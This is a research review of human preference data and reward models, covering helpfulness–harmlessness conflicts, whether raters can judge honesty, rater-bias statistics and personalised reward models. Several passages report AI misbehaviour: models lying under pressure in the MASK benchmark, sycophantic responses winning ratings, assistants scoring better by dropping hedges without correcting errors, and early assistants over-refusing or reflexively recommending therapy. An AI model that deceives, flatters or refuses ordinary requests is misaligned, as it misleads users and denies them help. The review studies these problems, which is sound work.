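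To find out why the small models struggle, Tanwar and Atanasova compared the neurons most active in the helpfulness models with those most active in the harmlessness models. The two groups overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. The researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the combined one. The two copies tended to push the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but showed little sign of doing so on helpfulness tests. A small model may therefore have trouble with both attributes partly because the two share neurons.

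*Distributional Preference Learning* offers a way to measure how much a single score leaves out. The method gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that A will beat B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If people's choices about similar responses conflict, the model can fit them better by increasing the spread. The share of all variation that comes from differences between the average scores, called r², then shows how much a single score captures. It was 0.89 for helpfulness choices, 0.77 for harmlessness choices and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method gave lower values but the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

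The drop to 0.53 means that the combined model often couldn't identify from the prompt which question the worker had answered. A model that always could would not need the extra spread. Some of the failures may be due to the model, but some prompts are ambiguous. Chehbouni and colleagues found that one worker who was supposed to provoke harmful behaviour had asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Nothing in that prompt shows that the worker would pick the more *harmful* response.

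Meta expected a single model to have trouble with this, so it trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It tested both on its own data and on Anthropic's:

| Test choices | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

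Neither model did worse than chance on the other's task, but both had trained on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. About 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness, while the helpfulness model's data included some of Meta's safety choices and outside datasets. The helpfulness model trailed the safety model by only 1.7 and 3.7 points on the two safety tests, which is good evidence that a single score can capture much of both attributes. The safety model was further behind on helpfulness, by 7.0 and 16.6 points.

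The safety model predicted helpfulness ratings poorly even when raters saw a clear difference between responses. When Meta's raters considered one response significantly more helpful than the other, the safety model scored that response higher only 64.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the helpfulness model. When the raters saw almost no difference, both models were close to chance.

To train the assistant, Llama 2's developers still needed one number per response. They used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. The resulting single scale measures safety for some responses and helpfulness for others.

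Even a score that suits both kinds of prompt can produce an unbalanced assistant. Early in Anthropic's project, many of the assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think the assistants had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. Refusing was easy to learn and already scored very well on hostile prompts, whereas writing a very helpful answer takes much more skill. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

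### What changes when responses become safer

The conflict also depends on which responses people compare. Suppose someone asks how to pick a lock, possibly to break into a house. One response gives full instructions, another refuses, and a third explains how to find a locksmith and prove that you live there. The full instructions may be more helpful than the refusal but less harmless. The third response is more helpful than the refusal and about as harmless, so choosing between those two requires no trade-off. If an assistant stops giving full instructions in cases like this, people will see fewer conflicts even if the requests stay the same.

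Dai and colleagues trained their assistant to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Within three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Pairs of responses from the original model would often contain one harmful and one safe response, while nearly all pairs from the final model would contain two safe ones.

Meta's experience suggests that helpfulness matters more when both responses are safe. Adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety model's training was especially useful for these pairs. Even a rater who is thinking about safety may prefer the more helpful of two safe responses.

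Tanwar and Atanasova's 2026 results don't show whether the conflict has faded in this way. Their reward models learned from choices Anthropic's workers made in or before 2022, and their refusal tests mostly compared a refusal with an answer. To find out, researchers could show people a full answer, a partial answer and a flat refusal to the same hostile request, and ask them to compare the responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. If the partial answer usually matches the refusal on harmlessness and comes close to the full answer on helpfulness, most of the conflict in the older data came from the responses people had to choose from. If people still find the full answer much more helpful, the conflict comes from the request itself.

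## Can raters judge honesty apart from helpfulness?

Raters can easily judge whether a response sounds honest, but they usually have to look something up to find out whether it is true. They can hardly ever tell from the response alone whether the AI is stating what it internally represents as true. If honesty ratings rise and fall with helpfulness ratings, that may be because raters had little else to base their honesty ratings on.

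### Truth, sincerity and apparent trustworthiness

People call an AI's statement honest in at least three senses:

- Truth: the statement is correct.
- Sincerity: the statement matches what the system represents as true.
- Apparent trustworthiness: the statement strikes a reader as reliable and well meant.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured truth and sincerity separately. They asked a model the same factual question several times in neutral wording and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement, and counted a response as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

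One of their questions is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so there are four possibilities:

| What the system represents as true | What it tells the user | True? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | yes | yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | no | no |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | no | yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | yes | no |

A rater sees only the second column. A rater who looks up the figure can tell whether a statement is true, but not whether a false one is a lie or an honest mistake, because both produce the same sentence. A rater who doesn't look it up can judge only the style, and all four answers could be equally fluent and confident.

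Honesty and knowledge can also vary independently. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were designed to elicit lies, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that honesty is just another aspect of competence.

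The definition of honesty in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* also requires well-calibrated confidence. A rater can't judge calibration from a single response and would have to check dozens of the assistant's claims against the confidence it expressed in them.

Hedging doesn't help raters much either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a rater who marks down hedging is using a real but weak cue. But when developers train an assistant on those ratings, it can score better by dropping the hedge without correcting the error.

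### Early evidence on confident mistakes

Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

The resulting reward model chose the better response in 86% of pairs on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But in all three of the errors it made with high confidence, it preferred a polished but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance.

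In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The honest response, which should have won, said only that it didn't know and suggested Google. The other explained the Electoral College at some length, but said that there were 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needed 250 of them (the correct number is 270). Anthropic's researchers had written this misleading response, which may have made the example unusually hard for the reward model, since it had learned only from text written by AI models. The honest response was also useless, so anyone who missed the errors would have had good reason to choose the other one.

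In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether confident wording makes people miss errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in the responses, and the researchers marked a subset for comparison. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more when the wording was assertive.

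The crowdworkers thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers suggest they found fewer because cautious responses were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison left out refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction. The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have biased their markings, but the bias would have to be large to reverse the direction of the difference.

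Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. That could be because assertive responses seem better or because good responses seem more assertive.

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for similar patterns in about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. They had the language model GPT-4-Turbo score each response on 29 properties, then estimated how much each property affected people's choices, expressed as a percentage. A property at 50% makes no difference, and one below 50% is something people dislike.

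People disliked responses that admitted a limit, particularly in casual conversation and when they had asked for something unsafe. If a user had expressed an opinion, the property that most helped a response win was support for that opinion. Errors had to be severe to matter much:

| Advantage of one response | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
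| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is slightly unfair to people, because GPT-4-Turbo was also used to decide what counted as an error, so its score partly reflects agreement with itself. People's near-indifference to minor errors doesn't depend on that comparison, but they may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared. Only the first would mean that people can't judge honesty.

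### What HUMAINE's trust question measured

Petrova and colleagues report that when HUMAINE's participants compared two models, they declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but 10% of the time on the overall winner. Ties made up 17% to 20% of answers about communication style and 32% to 39% of those about task performance, depending on the participant's age. Participants were therefore more decisive about style, which anyone can see, than about trust.

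Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the ties on trust: the models may be similarly trustworthy, or trustworthiness may be hard to judge in an ordinary conversation. They recommend testing it in special scenarios, such as requests for high-stakes advice. Until someone does, we can't tell from the tie rate which explanation is right.

The pilot study that produced the four dimensions combined honesty with empathy and fairness in a single rating under personality, so it couldn't have found a separate honesty factor. The ratings under trustworthiness were consistency, confidence and transparency. Even a decisive result on trust would therefore not have been a measure of honesty alone.

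In the votes, Prolific found that a response one standard deviation more flattering than its rival had 12% higher odds of winning, with the general strength of the models held constant. It would win an otherwise even match about 53% of the time. Without the control for model strength, the figure was 33%, because some weak models also flattered more. Responses whose confidence better matched the evidence had about 9% lower odds of winning. Achieving the user's goal had a larger effect than either, raising the odds by 28%.

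An AI judge scored flattery, calibration and goal achievement, so the results depend on its estimates of these qualities. The calibration scores are the least reliable, because scoring calibration properly requires knowing which claims are true. Some of the penalty for careful hedging may also be reasonable, if hedged answers are more often wrong.

### Can people see through flattery?

Experiments that vary flattery directly give a clearer picture of apparent trustworthiness. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them regardless of merit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted its capability more and thought it was more moral and had more integrity. A researcher who used those ratings to measure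 honesty would have scored the sycophantic AI as more honest.

People can choose a flattering AI without thinking it gives better advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call it objective. So at least some people distinguish an objective AI from a pleasant one, and many of them still prefer the pleasant one.

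An objective manner can come across as less respectful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an AI with an objective persona 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

But more flattery doesn't always lead to higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Participants noticed the differences, and their ratings of quality rose from critical responses to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for the most sycophantic. Raters can penalise heavy flattery because they can see it in the response, but this doesn't help them recognise when a mildly agreeable statement is false.

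### Why a missing honesty factor proves little

Raters who can't observe an attribute have two main options. They can decline to distinguish the responses, as most people did on HUMAINE's trust question, but then the ratings barely vary and can't form a factor. Or they can guess from their general impression, and then the attribute merges with helpfulness.

A small calculation shows how complete the merger can be. Suppose that helpfulness and truth are completely unrelated across a set of responses. Raters judge each response on several questions about helpfulness and several about honesty. All the ratings have a variance of 1, and we write them as

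helpfulness rating = 0.8 × helpfulness + noise

honesty rating = 0.2 × truth + 0.8 × helpfulness + noise

Raters here see only a little of the truth and infer the rest from how helpful the response seems. Two helpfulness ratings then correlate at 0.64, two honesty ratings at 0.68, and a helpfulness rating with an honesty rating at 0.64. A factor analysis would estimate the correlation between the two factors as 0.64/√(0.64 × 0.68), or 0.97, and most researchers would conclude from this that honesty and helpfulness were the same thing.

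If the raters instead check the facts, the weights in the honesty rating become 0.8 for truth and 0.2 for helpfulness. The correlation between a helpfulness rating and an honesty rating then falls to 0.16, and the estimated correlation between the factors falls to 0.24. The responses are the same in both cases, so these drops come only from the change in the raters' information.

This is one reason to be careful with the close link between correctness and helpfulness in NVIDIA's data. A separate honesty factor, if one appears, would also need careful interpretation. It may reflect how trustworthy a response seems, which people can judge from tone, and have little to do with whether its statements are true or sincere.

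A single score may predict people's choices very well while leaving out honesty, because people can't base a choice on something they don't perceive. The omission matters a great deal if developers take a high score as evidence that an assistant is honest.

### Do sources, expertise and fact-checking help?

Raters could check a response's claims. Many AI systems now cite web pages, and developers can hire experts or give raters fact-checking tools.

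Citations alone don't solve the problem. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on AI systems that search the web. For a sample of roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Responses with more supporting citations were more likely to win (a coefficient of 0.285), but so were responses with more irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and responses with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. Still, if users had routinely opened the links, we would expect a larger gap.

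Experts seem harder to impress with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers between answers to scientific questions. The researchers were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more citations than its rival (3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation) and slightly more likely to choose one that drew on a wider range of sources (1.8 points). In a second dataset of only 169 choices, annotators with PhDs also penalised citations that didn't match the reference list. A careful reader can spot such a mismatch without opening the source, though. The experts had access to the sources, but neither result shows that they checked the claims against them.

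Better evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people fact-checked 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The raters could search the web and had no special training in fact-checking. Their judgments matched labels from more careful raters 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker's matched 87.7% of the time. The best combination reached 91.3% by using the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence the AI found.

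When the tool showed its verdict with its reasoning or confidence, raters did worse than unaided raters on the sentences it had got wrong. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better than unaided raters if its verdict was right and no worse if it was wrong. So a fact-checking tool can mislead raters much as an assertive response can. In a later round, when the raters had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy without help, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy.

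Raters can therefore check whether a response is true, but it takes time. In the first round, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a response with 20 factual sentences would take one person about 48 minutes. The typical HUMAINE participant spent about 15 minutes on the whole task, including the conversation. Jain and colleagues asked only about factual accuracy, so we don't know how far their raters would have separated honesty from helpfulness, or whether they would have changed their minds about which response they preferred.

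Fact-checking still can't reveal sincerity, because it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. To do that, raters need more than one response. They could compare the assistant's answer with its answers to neutral versions of the same question, which is roughly what Ren and colleagues automated. A system that gave the same false answer every time would pass this test, whatever it represented internally. Researchers can sometimes examine those internal representations directly. Where they can't, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined", and collecting more human ratings wouldn't define it.

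## How can statistical models tell raters' tastes from habits and noise?

When two people judge the same response differently, they may want different things, use the rating scale differently, understand the question differently, or be careless. Statistical models can separate some of these causes, but usually only when the data record who gave each answer and each person gives many answers.

### Harsh raters and decisive raters

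Some teachers give lower marks than others for the same essay. Researchers often correct for this with the many-facet Rasch model. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that explain each answer by properties of the person and of the item. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here P(k) is the chance that a rater gives score k, such as 4 out of 5, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the next lower score. For AI responses, θ would be the quality of the response and δ the difficulty of the item being scored, since a high score may be harder to earn for accuracy than for politeness. The rater's severity is α, and τ_k is the threshold for score k. If θ is 1, δ and α are both 0.5, and τ_k is 0, the rater is equally likely to give a 4 or a 3. For a less severe rater, with an α of −0.5, the odds of a 4 over a 3 would be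 2.7 to 1.

The thresholds between scores show whether raters use the scale as intended. It should take a better response to move a rater from 4 to 5 than from 3 to 4. If the thresholds are out of order, some score is never the most likely one, whatever the quality of the response. Sachdeva and Boudol used 50,070 social media comments that people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. The question about genocide originally had five options, but the dataset's creators merged them into two because the thresholds were out of order. When nine AI models answered the original questions, they agreed closely with one another, but their thresholds for the question about violence were also out of order, so agreement among raters doesn't show that a rating scale works properly.

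Severity matters most when different people rate different responses, because a mediocre response may score well if it gets a lenient rater. Like a generous rater's extra point, it cancels out when one person compares two responses. Suppose raters mark each response as either good or not good, A's quality is 1, B's is 0, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0:

| | Lenient rater (severity −1) | Harsh rater (severity 1) |
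|---|---|---|
| Marks A as good | 88% | 50% |
| Marks B as good | 73% | 27% |
| Marks only A as good | 24% | 37% |
| Marks only B as good | 9% | 13% |
| A's share of the cases where only one is good | 73% | 73% |

The last row is the Bradley-Terry figure for a difference of one point. The odds that A is the good one are exp(θ_A − δ − α) / exp(θ_B − δ − α), so δ and α cancel.

Raters also differ in how consistent they are. The standard many-facet model does not account for this, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. More general versions multiply differences in quality by a separate factor for each rater. If A is one point better than B, a rater with a factor of 2 picks A 88% of the time and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, so both favour A but the first does so more consistently.

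*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied this idea to people's scores in PRISM. It fitted a straight line for each rater, with a slope and an offset that convert the reward model's score into that person's 0–100 rating. Because most people gave few ratings, the method pulls each line towards the average one. The fitted lines reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58%, but the share of pairs in which the model picked the right response stayed at 68.34%, because changing the offset or multiplying by a positive slope never changes which of two scores is higher.

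A rater's low factor can mean that they are careless or that they care little about the difference. *Users as Annotators* (2025) sorts users into casual and attentive types, but the data fit more than one solution, so the method needs an outside assumption, such as that the better of two AI models wins at most 70% of the time.

### Separate weights for each rater

Neither severity nor decisiveness can explain why one person usually picks A and another usually picks B. The simplest explanation is that they put different weights on the attributes, as Ruth and Omar do in the sedative example. Multidimensional item response theory can represent this as

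P(rater u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · (φ_A − φ_B))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The list φ_A holds A's score on each attribute, w_u holds the rater's weights, and the dot means that we multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results. In an exam, this kind of model gives each student several abilities and each question a list of how much it depends on each ability. Here the rater takes the place of the student, and the pair of responses takes the place of the question.

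Suppose A is one point more helpful than B but one point less harmless, so φ_A − φ_B = (1, −1). Ines has weights of (2, 1), so her total is 2 − 1 = 1 and she picks A 73% of the time. Paul has weights of (1, 2), so his total is −1 and he picks A 27% of the time. The table adds a second pair, in which A is one point better on both attributes:

| Rater | A more helpful, B more harmless | A better on both |
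|---|---|---|
| Ines (2, 1) | 73% | 95% |
| Paul (1, 2) | 27% | 95% |
| Ines and Paul pooled | 50% | 95% |
| Someone with equal weights (1.5, 1.5) | 50% | 95% |
| Someone who answers at random (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

Pooling again makes a conflict look like indifference. On these two pairs, the pooled results match those of a person with equal weights, who really is indifferent about the first pair. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know which choices were Ines's. The random rater is easier to spot, because people who care about the attributes should nearly always pick A in the second pair.

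Some personalised reward models use the same formula. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) both write a person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, then apply σ to the difference between two responses' rewards. The main difference from the psychometric version is that a neural network calculates φ from the text, so the model can also score responses that nobody has judged. Engineers call these models low-rank because a few weights per person and a few attributes per response are enough to fill a table of every person's reward for every response.

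Bose and colleagues also require each person's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. If some people like long answers and others dislike them, their model therefore needs two reward functions, one for each taste, whereas a model that allowed negative weights would need only one.

The number of dimensions in these models means something different from the number of factors in a factor analysis. If everyone weights the attributes the same way, one dimension is enough, however many attributes there are. The number of dimensions can therefore show how many ways people's tastes differ, but not how many qualities they care about.

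### How many dimensions, and which ones?

To choose the number of dimensions, researchers fit the model with one, two, three and so on, and test each version on held-out judgments. An extra dimension nearly always improves the fit to the original judgments, but it improves predictions of new ones only if it captures something lasting about the raters. It also adds a weight to estimate for each person, so the best number of dimensions depends on how many answers each person gives.

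With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from using more than six dimensions on PRISM. However, they had to add simulated answers from language models playing PRISM's participants, because the real participants had judged different prompts. Six is therefore not a good estimate of how many ways people's tastes differ.

As in factor analysis, the data don't determine what the dimensions are, even when their number is right. For example, we can replace helpfulness and harmlessness with their sum and their difference. For the first pair above, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2. Ines's weights become (1.5, 0.5), Paul's become (1.5, −0.5), and their totals are still 1 and −1. Both versions predict the same choices for every pair, but in the original Ines and Paul weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently, while in the new one they agree about overall quality and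 disagree about caution.

Shenfeld and colleagues note that any invertible transformation of the attributes has this effect, as long as the weights change to match. They penalised large weights to make training more stable, but rotating the axes doesn't change that penalty. They also asked GPT-4 to name the dimensions found in another dataset. Names such as "Informal vs. Formal" were close to the traits they had given their simulated users, but with real people they would have no such list to check against. To fix the axes, researchers need other information, such as separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness.

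### Types of rater, or a range of tastes?

Ines and Paul could belong to two distinct types of rater, or they could be two points on a continuous range. Latent-class models assume a small number of types. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), each type has its own Bradley-Terry scores, and nobody knows in advance which type each rater belongs to.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a separate assistant for each type by alternating between two steps. The first step calculates the chance that each rater belongs to each type, given that rater's choices. The second retrains each type's assistant, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to that type. Suppose half of all raters are like Ines and half are like Paul, and one rater picks the more helpful response in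 five of six pairs like the first one above. The odds that this rater is like Ines are exp(4), or 55 to 1, a 98% chance. After a single choice of the more helpful response, the chance would be 73%.

A model can also estimate a continuous distribution of weights across people instead of sorting people into types. Economists were using such random-coefficient models by 1980 to study demand for cars. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a spectrum, but types are easier to interpret and need less data.

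Distributional preference learning doesn't track which rater made each choice, so a large spread in a response's score could come from two camps of raters or from the same people choosing differently on different days.

### What pooled training optimises

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that when people differ in ways the data don't record, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each response beats the alternatives, averaged over people. This ranking can differ from one based on people's average satisfaction.

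*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two responses, X and Y. Nine out of ten people score X at 0.5 and Y at 1. The tenth also scores X at 0.5 but finds Y offensive and scores it at −10. X has the higher average score, 0.5 to Y's −0.1, but Y wins 56% of the comparisons, so training on everyone's pooled comparisons gives Y the higher score. The tenth person's strong dislike counts for little because each comparison records only which response was preferred, not by how much.

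The ranking also depends on which other responses people see. In a second example, there are two equally large groups:

| Response | First group's score | Second group's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If people compare only X and Y, Y wins 50.2% of the time. Adding Z, which neither group likes best, gives X the higher Borda count even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, because X beats Z 86% of the time and Y beats Z only 63% of the time.

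The average isn't a perfect standard either, since it assumes that one point means the same to everyone. We infer a person's points from how consistently they choose, so a decisive person would count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

### When choices between two responses cannot reveal types

Suppose each person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known attributes. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one choice between two responses, the choices don't always determine the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people.

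The proof uses two groups with exactly opposite tastes. If half the people have weights β and half have −β, then for any pair of responses, the share who choose A is

½σ(x) + ½σ(−x) = ½

where x is β · (φ_A − φ_B). The population splits evenly on every pair, whatever β is. If half of all people love long answers and half hate them, their choices look just like those of people who don't care about length.

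Asking people to pick the best of *three* responses can solve this. Suppose the long, medium and short responses have lengths of 1, 0 and −1, and half the people give length a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. The long and short responses will each get 44% of the choices and the medium one only 12%. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a general theorem from economics that one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of weights, given infinitely many people. The theorem also requires that the attributes vary enough, that the responses people see don't depend on their tastes, and that extreme weights are rare enough.

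The other solution is to ask each person about many pairs. In the table with Ines and Paul, Ines's log-odds of choosing A are 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. If her weights are w₁ and w₂, then w₁ − w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 3, so the weights are 2 and 1. In general, we need at least as many different kinds of comparison as there are attributes. We also need many answers of each kind, because we can't work out the odds from a single choice. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which can have thousands of features. Low-rank models make it more practical by assuming that people differ in only a few ways.

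Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for missing records of who made each choice. In a toy simulation, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two annotators' preferences without such records, because the model was built on the correct assumption that there were two annotators. The proof also depends on people having exactly opposite weights. If we could assume that everyone values both helpfulness and harmlessness, we could in principle distinguish an equal mix of people like Ines and Paul from people with equal weights. When A is one point more helpful than B and equally harmless, the mixed group picks A 80.6% of the time and the other group 81.8%. But detecting that gap would take thousands of comparisons, and a slight error in the formula could produce a gap just as large.

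### Repeating the question

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what we can learn from a single pair of responses without assuming any formula for the weights. If the choices are anonymous and people have to pick a winner, we learn only how often each response wins. An even split could mean at least three things:

| What people are like | A's share | Same person makes the same choice again | Says "no preference" if allowed |
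|---|---|---|---|
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question identifies the first case, and a "no preference" option separates the other two. Developers need to know which case they are in because they could usefully personalise the assistant only in the first.

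In less extreme cases, Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person disagrees with themselves. If half of all raters are like Ines and half are like Paul, two random raters will disagree about the first pair 50% of the time, while one rater who judges it twice will give different answers 39% of the time. The 11-point gap comes from lasting differences in taste. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 50%, leaving no gap.

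Repeated comparisons can also make a preference look firmer than it is. People may remember their first answer, or always settle a tie by picking the response on the left. Researchers can reduce these problems by leaving time between repeats and swapping the responses' positions.

### Answers that reflect no preference

Political scientists have long known that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that, on some political issues, people's answers months apart were almost unrelated. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings of AI responses are "non-attitudes" of this kind. Other ratings may reflect preferences that people construct on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

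When the same person rated very similar content more than once in PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36%. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in another.

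Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 pairs of PRISM ratings of identical content, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. They had chosen pairs whose ratings differed widely, so this doesn't mean that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, because PRISM participants rated up to four answers side by side and might score a plain greeting lower next to a better one.

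The inconsistency affected PluriHarms's overall results. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise.

But random noise can shift an average when a scale has limits. Someone who clicks anywhere between 0 and 100 will average about 50, which is too low for a very harmful prompt. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. In response to the charge that inconsistent annotators were careless, Ghafouri and colleagues say that even people who passed attention checks were inconsistent. They also say that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward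 model. The 18.6% shows how much the verdicts depend on which annotators are included, but it can't be used to tell which verdicts are right.

### Different meanings of "helpful"

Repeat tests can't catch every problem, because raters may each answer consistently while interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

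Psychometricians use tests of measurement invariance to check whether a question works the same way in different groups. One test fits the same factor model to each group and compares the loadings. If ratings of "helpful" correlate with "informative" in one group and with "supportive" in the other, the groups probably understand the word differently. To test for differential item functioning, researchers take responses that both groups rate equally on the other questions and check whether one group still rates them as more helpful. Interviews can then show how the raters understood the question.

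The weights in a multidimensional model can't show whether raters differ in what they value or in how they understand the question. A rater who thinks "helpful" means supportive may have the same weights as one who understands the question as intended but values support more. A clearer definition of "helpful" could tell them apart, since it should change only the first rater's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question when raters disagree about its meaning, and consider personalisation only when raters disagree about what they value.

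## Do individual tastes predict choices better than a shared score?

Models that learn each person's tastes have predicted real people's choices only slightly better than models that score each response the same for everyone, and sometimes no better. Most of the larger reported gains come from simulated users, and a bug inflated at least one of those gains. People seem to differ in lasting ways, but those differences rarely change which response they pick.

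### Splitting each person's weights in two

Many personalised reward models give each person a list of weights on a few shared reward functions. Such a list mixes what the person has in common with everyone else and what is peculiar to them. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by writing person u's weights as

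w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is that person's deviation from it. If w̄ is (1.5, 1.5), then Ines, whose weights are (2, 1), has a deviation of (0.5, −0.5), and Paul has the opposite. Training estimates both parts together, with a penalty on large deviations. Setting every deviation to zero afterwards leaves one shared score, and the change in accuracy shows how much the personal parts contributed.

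Eldagla and colleagues applied this to 1,029 participants in PRISM and 200 in a dataset called Community Alignment. Participants in Community Alignment picked the best of four responses, all written by one model that was sampled to produce varied views (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026). The 200 participants had a median of 225 pairs each, or about 75 separate choices, because each choice gives three pairs.

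On Community Alignment, an off-the-shelf reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices and the new model predicted 67.0%. Dropping the personal part lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between training runs, so the shared part accounted for the whole three-point gain. On both datasets, a score fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as a score fitted to someone else did.

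Removing the penalty on deviations made no difference, so the penalty doesn't explain why the personal part didn't help. The personal part also didn't help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. For 60 new people, using 5 to 50 of each person's choices to learn a deviation never beat using the shared score alone.

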